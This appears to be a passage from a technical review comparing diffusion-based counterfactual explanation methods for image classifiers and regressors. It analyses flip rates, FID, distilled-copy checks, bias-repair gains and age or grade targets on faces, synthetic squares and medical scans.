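| FastDiME, a faster DiME | 14% | 18% | 20% | −0.44 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 99.0% | 98.5% | −0.21 |
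| ACE, better of two versions | 81% | 95% | 97% | −0.25 |
| LDCE, text-based | 81% | 98% | 99% | −0.21 |
| LDCE, class-based | 88% | 100% | 99% | −0.06 |
| RCSB, 10% region | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.74 |
| RCSB, 30% region | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Luu and colleagues | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |

The methods that confine the edit have the highest flip rates on the hardest pair, although one would expect a restriction to lower them. But these methods differ from the older ones in much more than the mask. When Sobieski and colleagues used their guidance and regions with three other inpainting generators, the flip rates stayed between 96% and 100% on all three pairs, though the FIDs were much worse than RCSB's. The high flip rate therefore doesn't depend on RCSB's generator, which mainly makes the images more realistic.

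The figures for the older methods are less reliable. Sobieski and colleagues ran DiME, FastDiME and DVCE themselves. They searched for good settings, but DiME had reached 97% on faces after tuning. With a different explained model and different settings, Luu and colleagues got 83% from DVCE on zebra and sorrel, 25 points more than in the table. Guo and colleagues compare MaskDiME only with RCSB's 10% region. Against the 30% region, MaskDiME has no advantage in flip rate on zebra and sorrel, and its FID is worse (32.5 compared with 13.0).

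FID is even harder to compare between papers. The class-based LDCE scored 14.0 on 10,000 varied images but between 71 and 103 on the three animal pairs. Small samples raise FID, and so does changing the species in every image of a set. Leaving 70% to 90% of each picture untouched also lowers RCSB's FID.

### The price of the last few flips

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* plots how flip rate and image quality change together as guidance gets stronger. Its method, C-VCE, uses a diffusion model with an internal layer of named concepts, such as "smiling", that a user can switch on or off. A mask protects the parts of the picture that matter little to the target from edits. The baseline is a latent-space version of DVCE.

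At the baseline's chosen setting, its flip rate on smiles was 99.84% and its split FID, which measures the distance between edited pictures and different originals, was 11.65. Stronger guidance raised the flip rate to 100%, but it more than doubled the split FID, to above 24, and the edited faces developed glowing teeth and white patches. C-VCE kept a low split FID even at its strongest setting. At the setting chosen for the main comparison, its split FID was 11.42 and its flip rate was 97.88%. It therefore missed about 13 times as often as the baseline for a very small gain in realism.

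These flip rates come from an external classifier, and it is unclear whether it scored decoded images or latents. If it scored latents, the decoded images could have a different flip rate. The curves are still useful for choosing a guidance strength, because a single flip rate near 100% doesn't show whether the guidance is already strong enough to make realism collapse. MaskDiME's results suggest that a method can reach 100% without this collapse, at least when a mask keeps strong guidance away from most of the image.

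The generator can also prevent a counterfactual from reaching the target prediction. When the researchers tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination rare in the training photographs, the flip rate was 74.8% for the baseline and 1.3% for C-VCE. They count this as a strength because C-VCE avoided implausible pictures, while the baseline pasted on unconvincing beards. For a developer testing how a beard classifier treats women, however, C-VCE failed 98.7% of the time. The missing edits reflect which faces the generator has learned to make, so they don't show whether the classifier would recognise a beard on a woman.

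## Four diffusion methods compared on faces, squares and tissue images

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender and colleagues ran four diffusion methods on the same explained models, which avoids one problem with comparing flip rates between papers. DiME, FastDiME and ACE came from earlier work, and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) was their own. ACE's flip rate ranged from 99% on smiles to 3.4% on artificial squares. The four methods differ mainly in where they get their gradient and when they check the score.

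### DiME and its retries

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). To edit a face, DiME adds noise up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it step by step. At each step it does the following:

1. The diffusion model removes all the remaining noise from the current image without any guidance, which gives a clean picture.
2. The explained model scores this picture. DiME computes the gradient of a loss that rewards a high target logit and penalises distance from the original.
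3. DiME divides the gradient by √ᾱ_t, which converts it into a gradient for the noisy image, and uses it to shift the next denoising step.

The explained model therefore scores a finished picture instead of the blurred estimate that DVCE uses. This is slow because finishing the picture 60 times takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion model. Each finished picture is also only one random draw. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the target probability rose on average but fluctuated until about the last 20 steps.

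DiME's flip rate depends heavily on scoring clean pictures. On a small validation set, the rate was 97.9%. It fell to 19.7% when the model being explained scored the noisy images directly, and to 70.0% when every step used the gradient from the original photograph. With no guidance it was 8.6%, so adding and removing noise alone changed about one prediction in twelve.

If DiME finds no valid image with a weight of 8 on the classification term, it tries 10 and then 15. Used alone, these weights gave flip rates of 80.1%, 88.0% and 97.7%. All three failed on 2.1% of the faces, compared with the 0.05% expected if the failures had been independent, so nearly every face that failed at 15 had also failed at 8 and 10. The retries hardly improve on the flip rate of a weight of 15 alone, but they do improve the images. FID was 22.5 with retries and 25.9 with a weight of 15 throughout, because most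 faces needed only a weight of 8.

In the main experiments, DiME flipped 97.6% of predictions for smiles and 98.9% for age (young or old). These rates count any image on the target side of the decision boundary. One variant of DiME stopped guiding as soon as a clean picture had flipped the prediction. Its flip rate was almost the same, 97.3%, but the average target probability of the valid images fell from 0.92 to 0.65, so many of them would miss a threshold of 0.85.

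### FastDiME moves the mask into the search

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, which replaces DiME's finished pictures with the one-step estimate of the clean image, so each step needs only one run of the diffusion model. Editing 1,000 faces took 46 minutes with FastDiME and about 12 hours with DiME.

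FastDiME also limits where the picture can change. At every step in the second half of the process, it compares the current estimate with the original and masks the areas where the two hardly differ. It resets the pixels in those areas to the original with a matching amount of noise. The guidance continues after each reset, so later steps can make up for any part of the edit that the mask removed.

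FastDiME reached flip rates of 99.0% for smiles and 98.6% for age with the same three weights as DiME. Weng and colleagues say that most failures across all the methods happen because the model being explained is easy to fool. Such a model stops providing guidance once the prediction has flipped, even if the face is barely smiling.

### ACE searches first and repaints afterwards

ACE edits an image by running an adversarial attack through a diffusion model. In each of 50 updates, it adds a little noise to the current image, removes it in five denoising steps and gives the result to the explained model. It then backpropagates through the denoising steps and uses the gradient to change the image. Denoising removes the fine-grained noise typical of adversarial examples, so that noise does little to raise the score, but it preserves changes such as a raised corner of the mouth.

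After the last update, ACE repaints part of the image. It marks the pixels that changed most, along with their surroundings, and adds noise to the image again. While the diffusion model removes this noise, ACE keeps resetting everything outside the marked area to the original. This stage doesn't use the explained model, so repainting can change the prediction back, as Weng and colleagues point out.

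How often that happens depends on the search that came before. For ACE's own edits, repainting lowered the flip rate for age only from 99.55% to 99.35%, and the smile results changed just as little. Weng and colleagues then added ACE's repainting to FastDiME without its mask and tested it on 4,000 faces:

| Version of FastDiME | Flip rate, smiles | Flip rate, age |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, no repainting | 99.8% | 99.7% |
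| No mask, repainting at the end | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Mask inside the search | 98.8–99.8% | 98.7–99.9% |

Scoring the images before repainting would have given 99.8% validity for a method whose final images reached only 64%. ACE probably avoids this drop because its search applies a similar short denoising at every update, which favours changes that survive it. FastDiME's edits had not been through that denoising before repainting.

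Jeanneret and colleagues reported flip rates of at least 99.9% for ACE on driving scenes, where the model being explained predicts whether a car should go forward or slow down. On everyday photographs, the rate depended heavily on the distance penalty. With a squared penalty, the rates for the three animal pairs were 81% to 97%, as given earlier. With an absolute-value penalty, they were 47% for zebra and sorrel, 77% for cheetah and cougar, and 85% for the two breeds of cat.

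Flip rates for the same method can also differ between laboratories. Jeanneret and colleagues report that every version of ACE flipped the prediction at least 95% of the time. Using the same face classifier and diffusion model, Weng and colleagues measured 97.6% for smiles with the absolute-value penalty but 84.3% with the squared one. For age, they measured 96.2% and 77.5%. They don't explain why the squared penalty's rates are lower than Jeanneret and colleagues reported. ACE's images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than FastDiME's, so small differences in how the two groups stored or processed the images could have undone more of ACE's flips than FastDiME's.

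### SCE searches on a smoothed copy

SCE changes both the gradient and the order of the steps. Before editing an image, it trains a second network as a distilled copy of the explained model. The training images include adversarial examples and blends of two pictures, the target outputs are less extreme than usual, and the network uses smoother activation functions. The copy therefore responds more gradually to changes in the image than the explained model does.

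To edit an image, SCE repeats these steps:

1. It adds noise to the current image, removes it with the diffusion model and computes the gradient of the copy's score through the denoising steps.
2. It updates the image but blocks changes that it has already used in an earlier counterfactual for the same original.
3. It repaints the regions that have hardly changed.
4. It scores the repainted image with the real explained model and stops if the score has passed the threshold.

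SCE checks the score after repainting, so repainting can't undo a flipped prediction. Every image that passes the check is valid, and a miss means the search ran out of steps.

Like DVCE's helper, SCE's copy is a second model that influences the edit, but it is trained on the explained model's own outputs rather than on the labels of real photographs. If a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag, its copy should rely on the tag too. However, the copy may already assign the image to the target class when the real model does not, and its gradient may then no longer indicate how to change the real model's prediction.

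### Flip rates on six tasks

Bender and colleagues used six combinations of dataset and explained model. Two were ordinary face tasks, smiles and blond hair. Two used the faces with a copyright tag correlated with smiling, one with a ResNet-18 and the other a vision transformer. The fifth used artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background. The label depends on the brightness of the square, but the background usually matches it in the training data, so the classifier learns to use the larger background rather than the square. The sixth used images from Camelyon17 of tissue with and without tumours. Bender and colleagues selected them so that all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from another.

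| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% |
| Blond hair | 51.0% | 92.0% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% | 94.0% |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 59.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Squares | 3.4% | 31.9% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Tissue | 56.5% | 93.0% | 77.5% | 53.0% |

No method did well on all the image sets. ACE fell from 99% on smiles to 34% when the training faces had a tag, although the task and the network architecture stayed the same. Part of the drop may come from settings that suit ordinary faces better than other images. Jeanneret and colleagues describe their settings as rough estimates that users can adjust for each image.

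The figures for faces and tissue are all whole or half percentages, which suggests 100 to 200 attempts per method. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for SCE's 81% on smiles runs from about 72% to 88%, so SCE really was worse than its rivals on the easiest task. The difference between 91% and 92% on blond hair is too small to distinguish from chance.

Bender and colleagues don't explain SCE's result on smiles. One possible cause is a mismatch between the copy and the explained model. Another is the rule against repeating a change. Bender and colleagues generated two counterfactuals per face to measure diversity, and if the flip rate counts both, the second had to flip the prediction without using the first one's edit. In one example, SCE reduced a smile once with heavy makeup and once by outlining the face in black.

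### Why the search stalls on squares

When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothed copy and searched with the explained model's own gradient, SCE's flip rate on squares dropped from 100% to 2%. This version is similar to ACE, which reached 3.4%. The targets were reachable, since the full method reached them all with the same diffusion model. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to plateaus and local minima, which also stopped some of the searches on handwritten digits.

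A simplified example shows why smoothing helps. Suppose the background's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the target score is 0.05 below a brightness of 0.5 and 0.95 above it. A search that starts at 0.3 doesn't move because the gradient there is zero, even though raising the brightness by just over 0.2 would bring the score to 0.95.

We can smooth the score at each brightness by averaging it over all brightness values up to 0.3 away. At a brightness of 0.3, the averaging window runs from 0 to 0.6, and a sixth of it lies above the jump. The smoothed score there is 0.20, with a slope of 1.5 towards the target. The slope stays the same up to a brightness of 0.5, where the smoothed score is also 0.5. With a window of only 0.1 on each side, the search would still find no slope at 0.3, because the window wouldn't reach the jump.

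Smoothing also removes small ripples. Suppose the score on the plateau wobbles up and down by 0.02 every 0.05 units of brightness. The slope of the ripple reaches 2.5, but a search that follows it with small steps stops at the nearest crest, at most 0.025 away, because the crest is a local minimum of the loss. The wide window covers exactly 12 ripples, which cancel out, so the smoothed slope is again 1.5.

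SCE doesn't compute such averages, because doing so over all the pixels of an image would take far too much computation. Training the copy on altered and blended pictures has a similar effect.

The experiment can't prove that plateaus caused the failures, because it removed the entire copy at once, and training on adversarial examples also makes a network's gradients follow visible features. The explained model's own gradient may have been mostly fine-grained noise, nearly all of which the diffusion model would have filtered out. In either case, the search had almost no usable gradient.

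### Flips that a second copy shares

A valid image can still be an adversarial example, so Bender and colleagues distil the explained model again, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of valid images that also flip this new copy:

non-adversarial rate = N_both / N_flipped

A distilled copy's prediction should flip when an edit changes only the copyright tag, unlike that of a separately trained oracle, so the copy is a better check for a biased model. On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, all of SCE's valid images also flipped the new distilled copy's prediction.

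The non-adversarial rate leaves out attempts that failed to flip the explained model. ACE scored 100% on squares, but only 3.4% of its attempts flipped that model. Multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the flip rate gives the joint success rate, N_both / N_total. For DiME on the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, this gives 0.885 × 0.124, or about 11%.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
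| Smiles | 97.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Blond hair | 41.0% | 59.0% | 39.2% | 89.0% |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 19.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 94.0% |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 32.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Squares | 3.4% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% |
| Tissue | 16.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.0% |

DiME had the highest flip rate, or tied for it, on four of the six tasks, but it never had the highest joint success rate. SCE had the highest joint success rate on every task except plain smiles, where it ranked last. It led even on tissue, where its flip rate was the lowest.

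The results for squares held up when Bender, Kunz and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds in their 2026 follow-up. The average joint rates were 92% for SCE, 8% for DiME, 7% for FastDiME and 1% for ACE.

### Does the check favour SCE?

SCE searches for edits on one distilled copy of the explained model, and the validity check uses another. An edit designed for the first copy may therefore be more likely to flip the second copy's prediction than an edit designed for the explained model. SCE's advantage would be larger if Bender and colleagues made both copies with the same smoothing.

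Searching on a smoothed copy is not enough to pass the check. In a partial test, a version of SCE without the diffusion model still searched on the copy, but its non-adversarial rate on squares was only 41.4%, compared with 96.1% for the full method. Its flip rate was 48.5%, so about 20% of all attempts flipped both models.

This doesn't rule out a smaller advantage, which could be measured by comparing the full method with a version that keeps the diffusion model but searches on the explained model directly. Bender and colleagues ran that version and found a non-adversarial rate of 50%, but its flip rate was only 2%, so the 50% is based on a handful of images at most.

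The advantage doesn't seem overwhelming on the other tasks. On plain smiles, ACE had a higher non-adversarial rate than SCE (98.0% against 92.6%), even though it never used a copy. With the vision transformer, more than a third of SCE's valid images failed the check. A fairer design would also run ACE on the smoothed copy, or judge all four methods with an unsmoothed copy that has a different architecture.

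Some of the disagreement may come from the copy's own errors, as with an oracle, so the rate is easier to interpret alongside how often the two models agree on unedited images.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues treat such checks as necessary but not sufficient, and give more weight to whether the images help repair the model being explained.

### Repairing the explained model

The repair test uses the retraining method described earlier, which adds "false" counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels. The explained model starts with a known bias, and a teacher, usually an oracle trained on data without the bias, picks out the false counterfactuals. After retraining, the researchers measure accuracy on unbiased test images:

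gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

A model that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy has a gain of 50%, because it now makes half as many errors. A negative gain means the retraining made the model less accurate.

For the squares, the most useful images are ones the biased training data lacks, such as a bright square on a dark background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that edits that change only the misleading feature tend to produce images in these rare groups. Edits that change the correct feature usually produce images in groups that are already large, which would make the imbalance worse.

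Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested whether the teacher's judgement matters by having a teacher accept or reject images at random. The retrained model was no better than guessing, so the gains can't come from extra training images alone.

Bender and colleagues ran the test on the four tasks with a known bias:

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
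| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Squares | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Tissue | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

The flip rate predicts these gains poorly. DiME flipped 88.5% of predictions on the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, but its images removed only 3% of the model's errors. The joint success rate predicts the gains much better, and on all four tasks the same two methods rank first and second on both measures. SCE ranks first each time. Because the gain is measured without the second copy, this is the best evidence that SCE's high joint rates aren't just a product of the check.

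Another reason for the low gains of DiME and FastDiME on squares is that their edited images rarely or never revealed the classifier's shortcut, so a teacher couldn't correct it. The biased classifier relies on the background, and Bender and colleagues found that DiME's valid images never changed the background and FastDiME's rarely did.

The gains vary widely between experiments. FastDiME's gain on squares was −3.3% in this comparison. Bender, Delzer and colleagues later used FastDiME to raise a model's accuracy on squares from 51.1% to 88.1%, a gain of 76%, and in the 2026 follow-up its gain was 66%. DiME's gains in the same three experiments were 9%, 0% and 69%. ACE's gain in the follow-up averaged 38.8% over four runs with a standard deviation of 38.8 points, as would happen if the repair worked well in two runs and did nothing in the other two.

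The follow-up figures also weaken the link between joint success and gain, since DiME achieved a gain of 69% with a joint success rate of only 8%. A repair may need a certain number of informative images rather than a high success rate. The follow-up discards images that didn't flip the model's prediction, so a method that often fails might take longer but still supply enough good examples. On the tagged faces, Bender, Delzer and colleagues found almost no difference between ACE and SCE, with accuracies of 79.4% and 79.6% after the repair. SCE's advantage is its reliability, since it was the only one of the four methods that improved the model on all three of their datasets.

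Missed targets can do more harm when researchers use the images to measure a bias. Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to remove pacemakers and chest drains from some X-rays and add them to others. They recorded how much the outputs of separate diagnostic classifiers changed. They had trained some of these classifiers on data in which every patient with the disease also had the device. For classifiers trained this way, removing pacemakers lowered the disease score by 0.40 on average, but removing drains lowered it by only 0.04.

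Many of the drains were probably still recognisable after the removal, in which case the test understated how much the second classifier's diagnosis depended on them. The network that detects drains changed its output by only 0.22 on average after the removal, compared with 0.76 for the network that detects pacemakers. Adding the devices, by contrast, raised the two classifiers' scores by similar amounts, 0.26 for pacemakers and 0.22 for drains. Both classifiers also lost most of their accuracy on balanced data, where their AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.98 to 0.58 for pacemakers and to 0.65 for drains.

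## Aiming at an exact score: ages and graded probabilities

When the explained model is a regressor, the target prediction is a single number, such as an age of 80. Any image past a classifier's decision boundary reaches the target class, but a face can miss a target age in either direction, for example with a prediction of 74 or 87. A continuous output will almost never equal 80 exactly, so success has to be defined with a tolerance, such as five years either way. A tolerance is also needed when a developer wants an image to which a classifier gives a particular probability, such as 0.6.

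A distance penalty also does more damage here. Suppose ages run from 0 to 1, so that 0.80 means 80 years, and the original prediction lies a gap D below the target. If the prediction rises by one unit per unit of distance u, then the penalised loss with squared error and a squared penalty is

(D − u)² + λu²

and its minimum leaves a gap of λD/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, a face that starts at 25 ends at 69, which is 11 years short of 80. A classifier that separates young from old at 50 would count this edit as a flip with 19 years to spare. To bring the face within five years of the target, λ can't exceed 0.1. A face that starts at 60 ends at 76 even with λ = 0.25, so here too the right weight depends on the starting point.

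The minimum of such a loss always falls short of the target, so overshoots have other causes, such as large search steps or changes to the image after the last score check.

### Requesting a score from a generator

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to produce an image at whatever score the user requests. They divided the range of probabilities into equal bins, so a step of 0.1 gives ten bins. An encoder compresses the original image into a code, and the generator turns this code and the number of the requested bin into a new image. A second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. Other terms in the training loss penalise errors in reproducing the original, both directly and from the edited version.

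The term for the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested probability q and the obtained probability p:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This loss is zero only when q equals p, and it grows as q moves away from p in either direction. For a requested score of 0.8, the loss is 0.09 for an image that scores 0.6 and 0.14 for one that scores 0.95. Cross-entropy towards the class would instead be lower for the image at 0.95.

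The term acts only during training. To edit a new image, the generator runs once and returns the result, whatever its score.

Singla and colleagues plotted the requested scores against the classifier's scores for the generated images. A perfect generator would put every point on the diagonal. They call the match "almost perfect" for young and old faces, but say it was weaker for smiles and for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on chest X-rays. They give no average error and take the rising trend in the plot as evidence that the images fit the requests.

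A rising trend is weaker evidence than a close match. If a generator returned images scoring 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for requests of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation would be perfect, but the first and last images would each miss their target by 0.2. The plot is more useful than a correlation coefficient because it would show these misses as a line flatter than the diagonal.

Giving the score term more weight made the images less realistic. For young and old faces, FID was 44.9 without the term, 53.4 with a weight of 1, 62.4 with a weight of 10 and 71.2 with a weight of 100.

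Singla and colleagues also tested whether people could see the gradation. They showed online workers two edited versions of a face and asked which looked younger. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The majority of eight workers was right for 94% of pairs from opposite ends of the scale, but for only 73% of pairs that could lie closer together. For smiles, the figures were 89.5% and 66%. A generator can therefore hit two neighbouring scores with pictures whose difference people don't reliably notice.

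On the X-rays, the average size of the heart rose with the requested score, although the generator received no information about heart size. But among images that the classifier scored above 0.9 for cardiomegaly, the hearts in edited and real X-rays still differed in average size (p < 0.01). A follow-up on chest X-rays, *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021), compared several kinds of explanation in a study with radiology residents. Only its counterfactuals significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation.

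### Editing a face towards age 80 or 10

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, edited celebrity faces to change the output of a network that predicts age. The target was 80 for faces labelled "young" and 10 for faces labelled "old". They tried two methods. The pixel method adapts ACE, so it searches through a diffusion model and then repaints part of the picture. The latent method uses a diffusion autoencoder to split a picture into a short code for its overall content and a noise map for the fine detail, then changes only the code during the search.

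Both methods minimise the squared error between the predicted and the requested age, and stop once the difference is at most 0.05. Ha and Bender put ages on a scale from 0 to 1 but don't define its end points. If 1 stands for 100 years, the tolerance is five years. Ha and Bender chose this tolerance to be similar to the regressor's validation error, which is sensible because a closer match would mean little for a model that is typically off by about that much.

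A search that stops at the first acceptable image tends to end at the edge of the tolerance nearest its starting point. Young faces would finish at a predicted age of about 75 and old ones at about 15, so even a search that always succeeds leaves the predictions a few years short of the target.

Ha and Bender had to drop ACE's distance penalty from the pixel method because it kept the predicted age from moving. The small scale of the squared error probably contributed. Moving a face's predicted age from 25 to 80 lowers the squared error by only 0.30, whereas the cross-entropy for a class can fall by 6.9 when its probability starts at 0.001. The photographs contain 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 colour values. If an edit changes each value by 0.01 on average, the absolute distance is 1,966, and an absolute-value penalty outweighs the 0.30 reduction unless its weight λ is below about 0.00015.

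The latent method penalizes the absolute distance between the two codes, with a weight of 0.00001. Ha and Bender tried weights from 0.000001 to 0.01. Without the penalty, the edits were aggressive and included changes unrelated to age. With a penalty on the pixels instead of the code, neither the picture nor the predicted age changed much.

The chosen penalty is weak. When the prediction is six years from the target, moving it one year closer lowers the squared error by 0.0011. A penalty weight of 0.00001 would block that step only if the step required changing the code by more than 110 units. With a weight of 0.01, a change of 0.11 units would be enough.

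The two methods also differ in which image they score. The latent method decodes the latent code at every step and runs the regressor on the resulting image. The pixel method, like ACE, repaints the image after its last check. If an edit stopped at a predicted age of 75.1, repainting would only have to lower the prediction by a fraction of a year to put it outside the tolerance again.

### Errors that leave out the requested age

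Ha and Bender don't report how many finished images met the tolerance, explaining that regression has no fixed threshold for computing a flip rate. But their stopping rule uses a threshold of 0.05 from the target, and the share of finished images within it would have been a direct counterpart to the flip rate.

Instead, they adapt the oracle score for classes. They train a second regressor o and average its disagreement with the explained regressor r:

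oracle error = (1/N) Σ |r(x′) − o(x′)|

| Measure | Pixel method | Latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle error, faces | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| FID, faces | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Faces recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Colour error, squares | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| Background error, squares | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| FID, squares | 38.1 | 121.9 |

On a scale of 100 years, the two regressors disagreed by an average of 26 years about the pixel method's faces and 18 years about the latent method's. The formula doesn't include the requested age, so failed edits can score well, as they can with the oracle score for classes. If a search for age 80 gets stuck at 40 and both regressors predict 40, the error for that face is zero.

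If the searches all succeeded, leaving the explained regressor's predictions within five years of the target, the oracle's predictions must have missed the target by at least 21 years on average for the pixel method and 13 for the latent method. Ordinary prediction errors are unlikely to account for all of this, because two regressors that are each off by five years on average can't differ by more than ten years on average. Many of the edits, especially those made with the pixel method, therefore seem to have exploited peculiarities of the explained regressor.

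Ha and Bender trained all the oracle's layers so that it would be less likely to share weaknesses with the explained regressor. The regressor has the same architecture, but it reuses the frozen features of ACE's face classifier, and only its last layer is new.

The second half of the table comes from artificial pictures of a small red square on a plain background. The regressor predicts how red the square is, and the search pushes dark squares towards bright and bright ones towards dark. A program can read the square's colour from the picture and compare it with the requested value, so no oracle is needed. The pixel method came closer to the requested colour and changed the background less. The latent method lost the fine noise in these pictures, which helps explain its high FID.

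The colour error is a better test than the oracle error of whether the picture shows the target, but it doesn't measure validity, because it leaves out the explained regressor's prediction. If colours also run from 0 to 1 and every prediction ended within 0.05 of its target, an average colour error of 0.13 would mean that the regressor was wrong about the edited squares by at least 0.08 on average. The published averages could also mean that the regressor was accurate and many of the searches missed the tolerance.

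The FIDs on faces show that reaching an age of 80 is much harder than changing the class. ACE had FIDs of 1.45 and 2.08 when it only had to move a face across the boundary between young and old, while the pixel method built on ACE had an FID of 30.9 when the target was 80.

### Why the exact number matters

Requesting a series of exact ages can show which features matter at each age. Ha and Bender took one face with a predicted age of 20 and requested versions with predicted ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Between 20 and 40, the latent method's main change was to add an earring. By 60, the jaw, neck and wrinkles had become more important, and at 80 the lips and eyebrows were thinner. These findings are reliable only if the images hit their targets. If the image meant for 40 scored 55, a developer would associate the earring with the wrong age range.

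When the target was 20, which the face already met, the latent method changed nothing, but the pixel method still altered the picture slightly because it always repaints.

The latent method also often added glasses when it aged a young face. To check whether glasses affect the predicted age, Ha and Bender used a separate image editor to add them to several faces from the dataset. The prediction rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This confirms that the regressor responds to glasses, whether or not the original edits had reached 80. But the average rise is only about an eighth of the change from 25 to 80.

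### Measuring the distance from the target

Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, do measure how far the explained model's prediction lies from the target. They took chest X-rays of 500 healthy people aged 40 to 70 and searched for versions with a predicted age of 20. Their validity measure for a target t is the average relative error:

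(1/N) Σ |t − f(x′)| / t

The TraCE method bases its tolerance on the model's uncertainty. The regressor outputs an age and the half-width δ of an interval around it, and the prediction loss falls to zero once the target lies inside the interval by a small margin. For example, a prediction of 23 with a half-width of 5 would satisfy a target of 20. Another term in the loss keeps δ small, because otherwise the search could succeed by finding an image for which the regressor's uncertainty is very high.

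TraCE had a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the next best method, which used five networks, and 2.49 for a plain penalised search. With a target age of 20, these would be average misses of about 3, 9 and 50 years. The last figure is odd. With an accurate regressor, leaving every X-ray unchanged would give a relative error between 1.0 and 2.5, and it would reach 2.5 only if all the patients were 70. Either the plain search often moved the predicted age away from 20, or the published numbers don't use the units that the formula implies. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the errors in years.

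Relative error makes results for different target ages hard to compare. A four-year miss counts as 0.20 when the target is 20 but as 0.05 when it is 80. TraCE's regressor also scores latent codes instead of finished X-rays.

### Moving a scan to a grade of disease

Doctors often grade a disease in ordered steps instead of measuring it on a continuous scale. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, reach a requested grade by calculation, without a search. They train a diffusion autoencoder on unlabelled scans and fit a linear classifier that separates healthy from diseased scans in its latent space. A straight line then converts a scan's signed distance h from the classifier's boundary into a grade:

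g = a · h + c

To get from grade g to a target grade g*, they move the code by (g* − g)/a at right angles to the boundary and decode it. If a is 0.5, going from grade 1 to grade 3 takes a move of 4 units. In the latent space, this move reaches the target exactly, with no penalty to stop it short. This works only because the model being explained is linear in the generator's latent space, so the method can't explain an existing network that takes pixels as input.

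Any score computed from the shifted code would match the target by construction. The decoded picture might receive a different grade if the model encoded and graded it again. Atad and colleagues show edited scans with the model's own scores, but they don't report how often the finished scans have the requested grade.

A clinician also reviewed examples and found clear failures. One edited scan of a spinal disc was supposed to show grade V, the most severe, in which the disc has collapsed. The clinician saw only a slight loss of signal and height and thought it should be grade II. The model may still grade the edited scan as V, since its grades on real disc scans were wrong by almost 0.9 of a grade on average.

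Requests for intermediate grades are the least certain. For fractured vertebrae, Atad and colleagues fitted the line using only healthy vertebrae and the most severe fractures, and assumed that the two middle grades were evenly spaced between them. When they used three of the four grades instead, a cubic curve had an F1 score (a measure of grading accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The true relation is probably curved, so an image generated from a code halfway along the line may not show a moderate fracture. In one example, the central vertebra didn't change, while the one above it became more fractured as the requested grade rose.

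### Three summaries of five images

Suppose three generators each edit the same five young faces towards a predicted age of 80, with a tolerance of five years. In this invented example, the explained regressor gives the finished images the following ages:

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 79 | 74 | 68 |
| Image 2 | 81 | 73 | 92 |
| Image 3 | 80 | 74 | 72 |
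| Image 4 | 78 | 74 | 88 |
| Image 5 | 47 | 73 | 80 |
| **Mean absolute error** | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| **Bias (mean of prediction minus target)** | −7.0 | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| **Share within five years** | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A different generator does best on each measure. Generator B has the smallest mean error, although none of its images is valid. Generator C has no bias, but only because its overshoots cancel its shortfalls. Generator A has the most valid images but also the worst bias, and a single face accounts for −33 of the total −35 years.

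B misses by nearly the same amount each time, so a lighter penalty or requesting 86 might fix all five images. For A, only image 5 needs fixing, and there the search may have stalled or the target may be unreachable. C's errors go in both directions, so shifting the requested value wouldn't help.

The share of images within tolerance can change abruptly when the tolerance changes. With a tolerance of seven years, B's share would rise from 0% to 100%, while A's and C's would stay the same. A classifier with its boundary at age 50 would give B and C a flip rate of 100% and A a flip rate of 80%, which nearly reverses the ranking by exact age.

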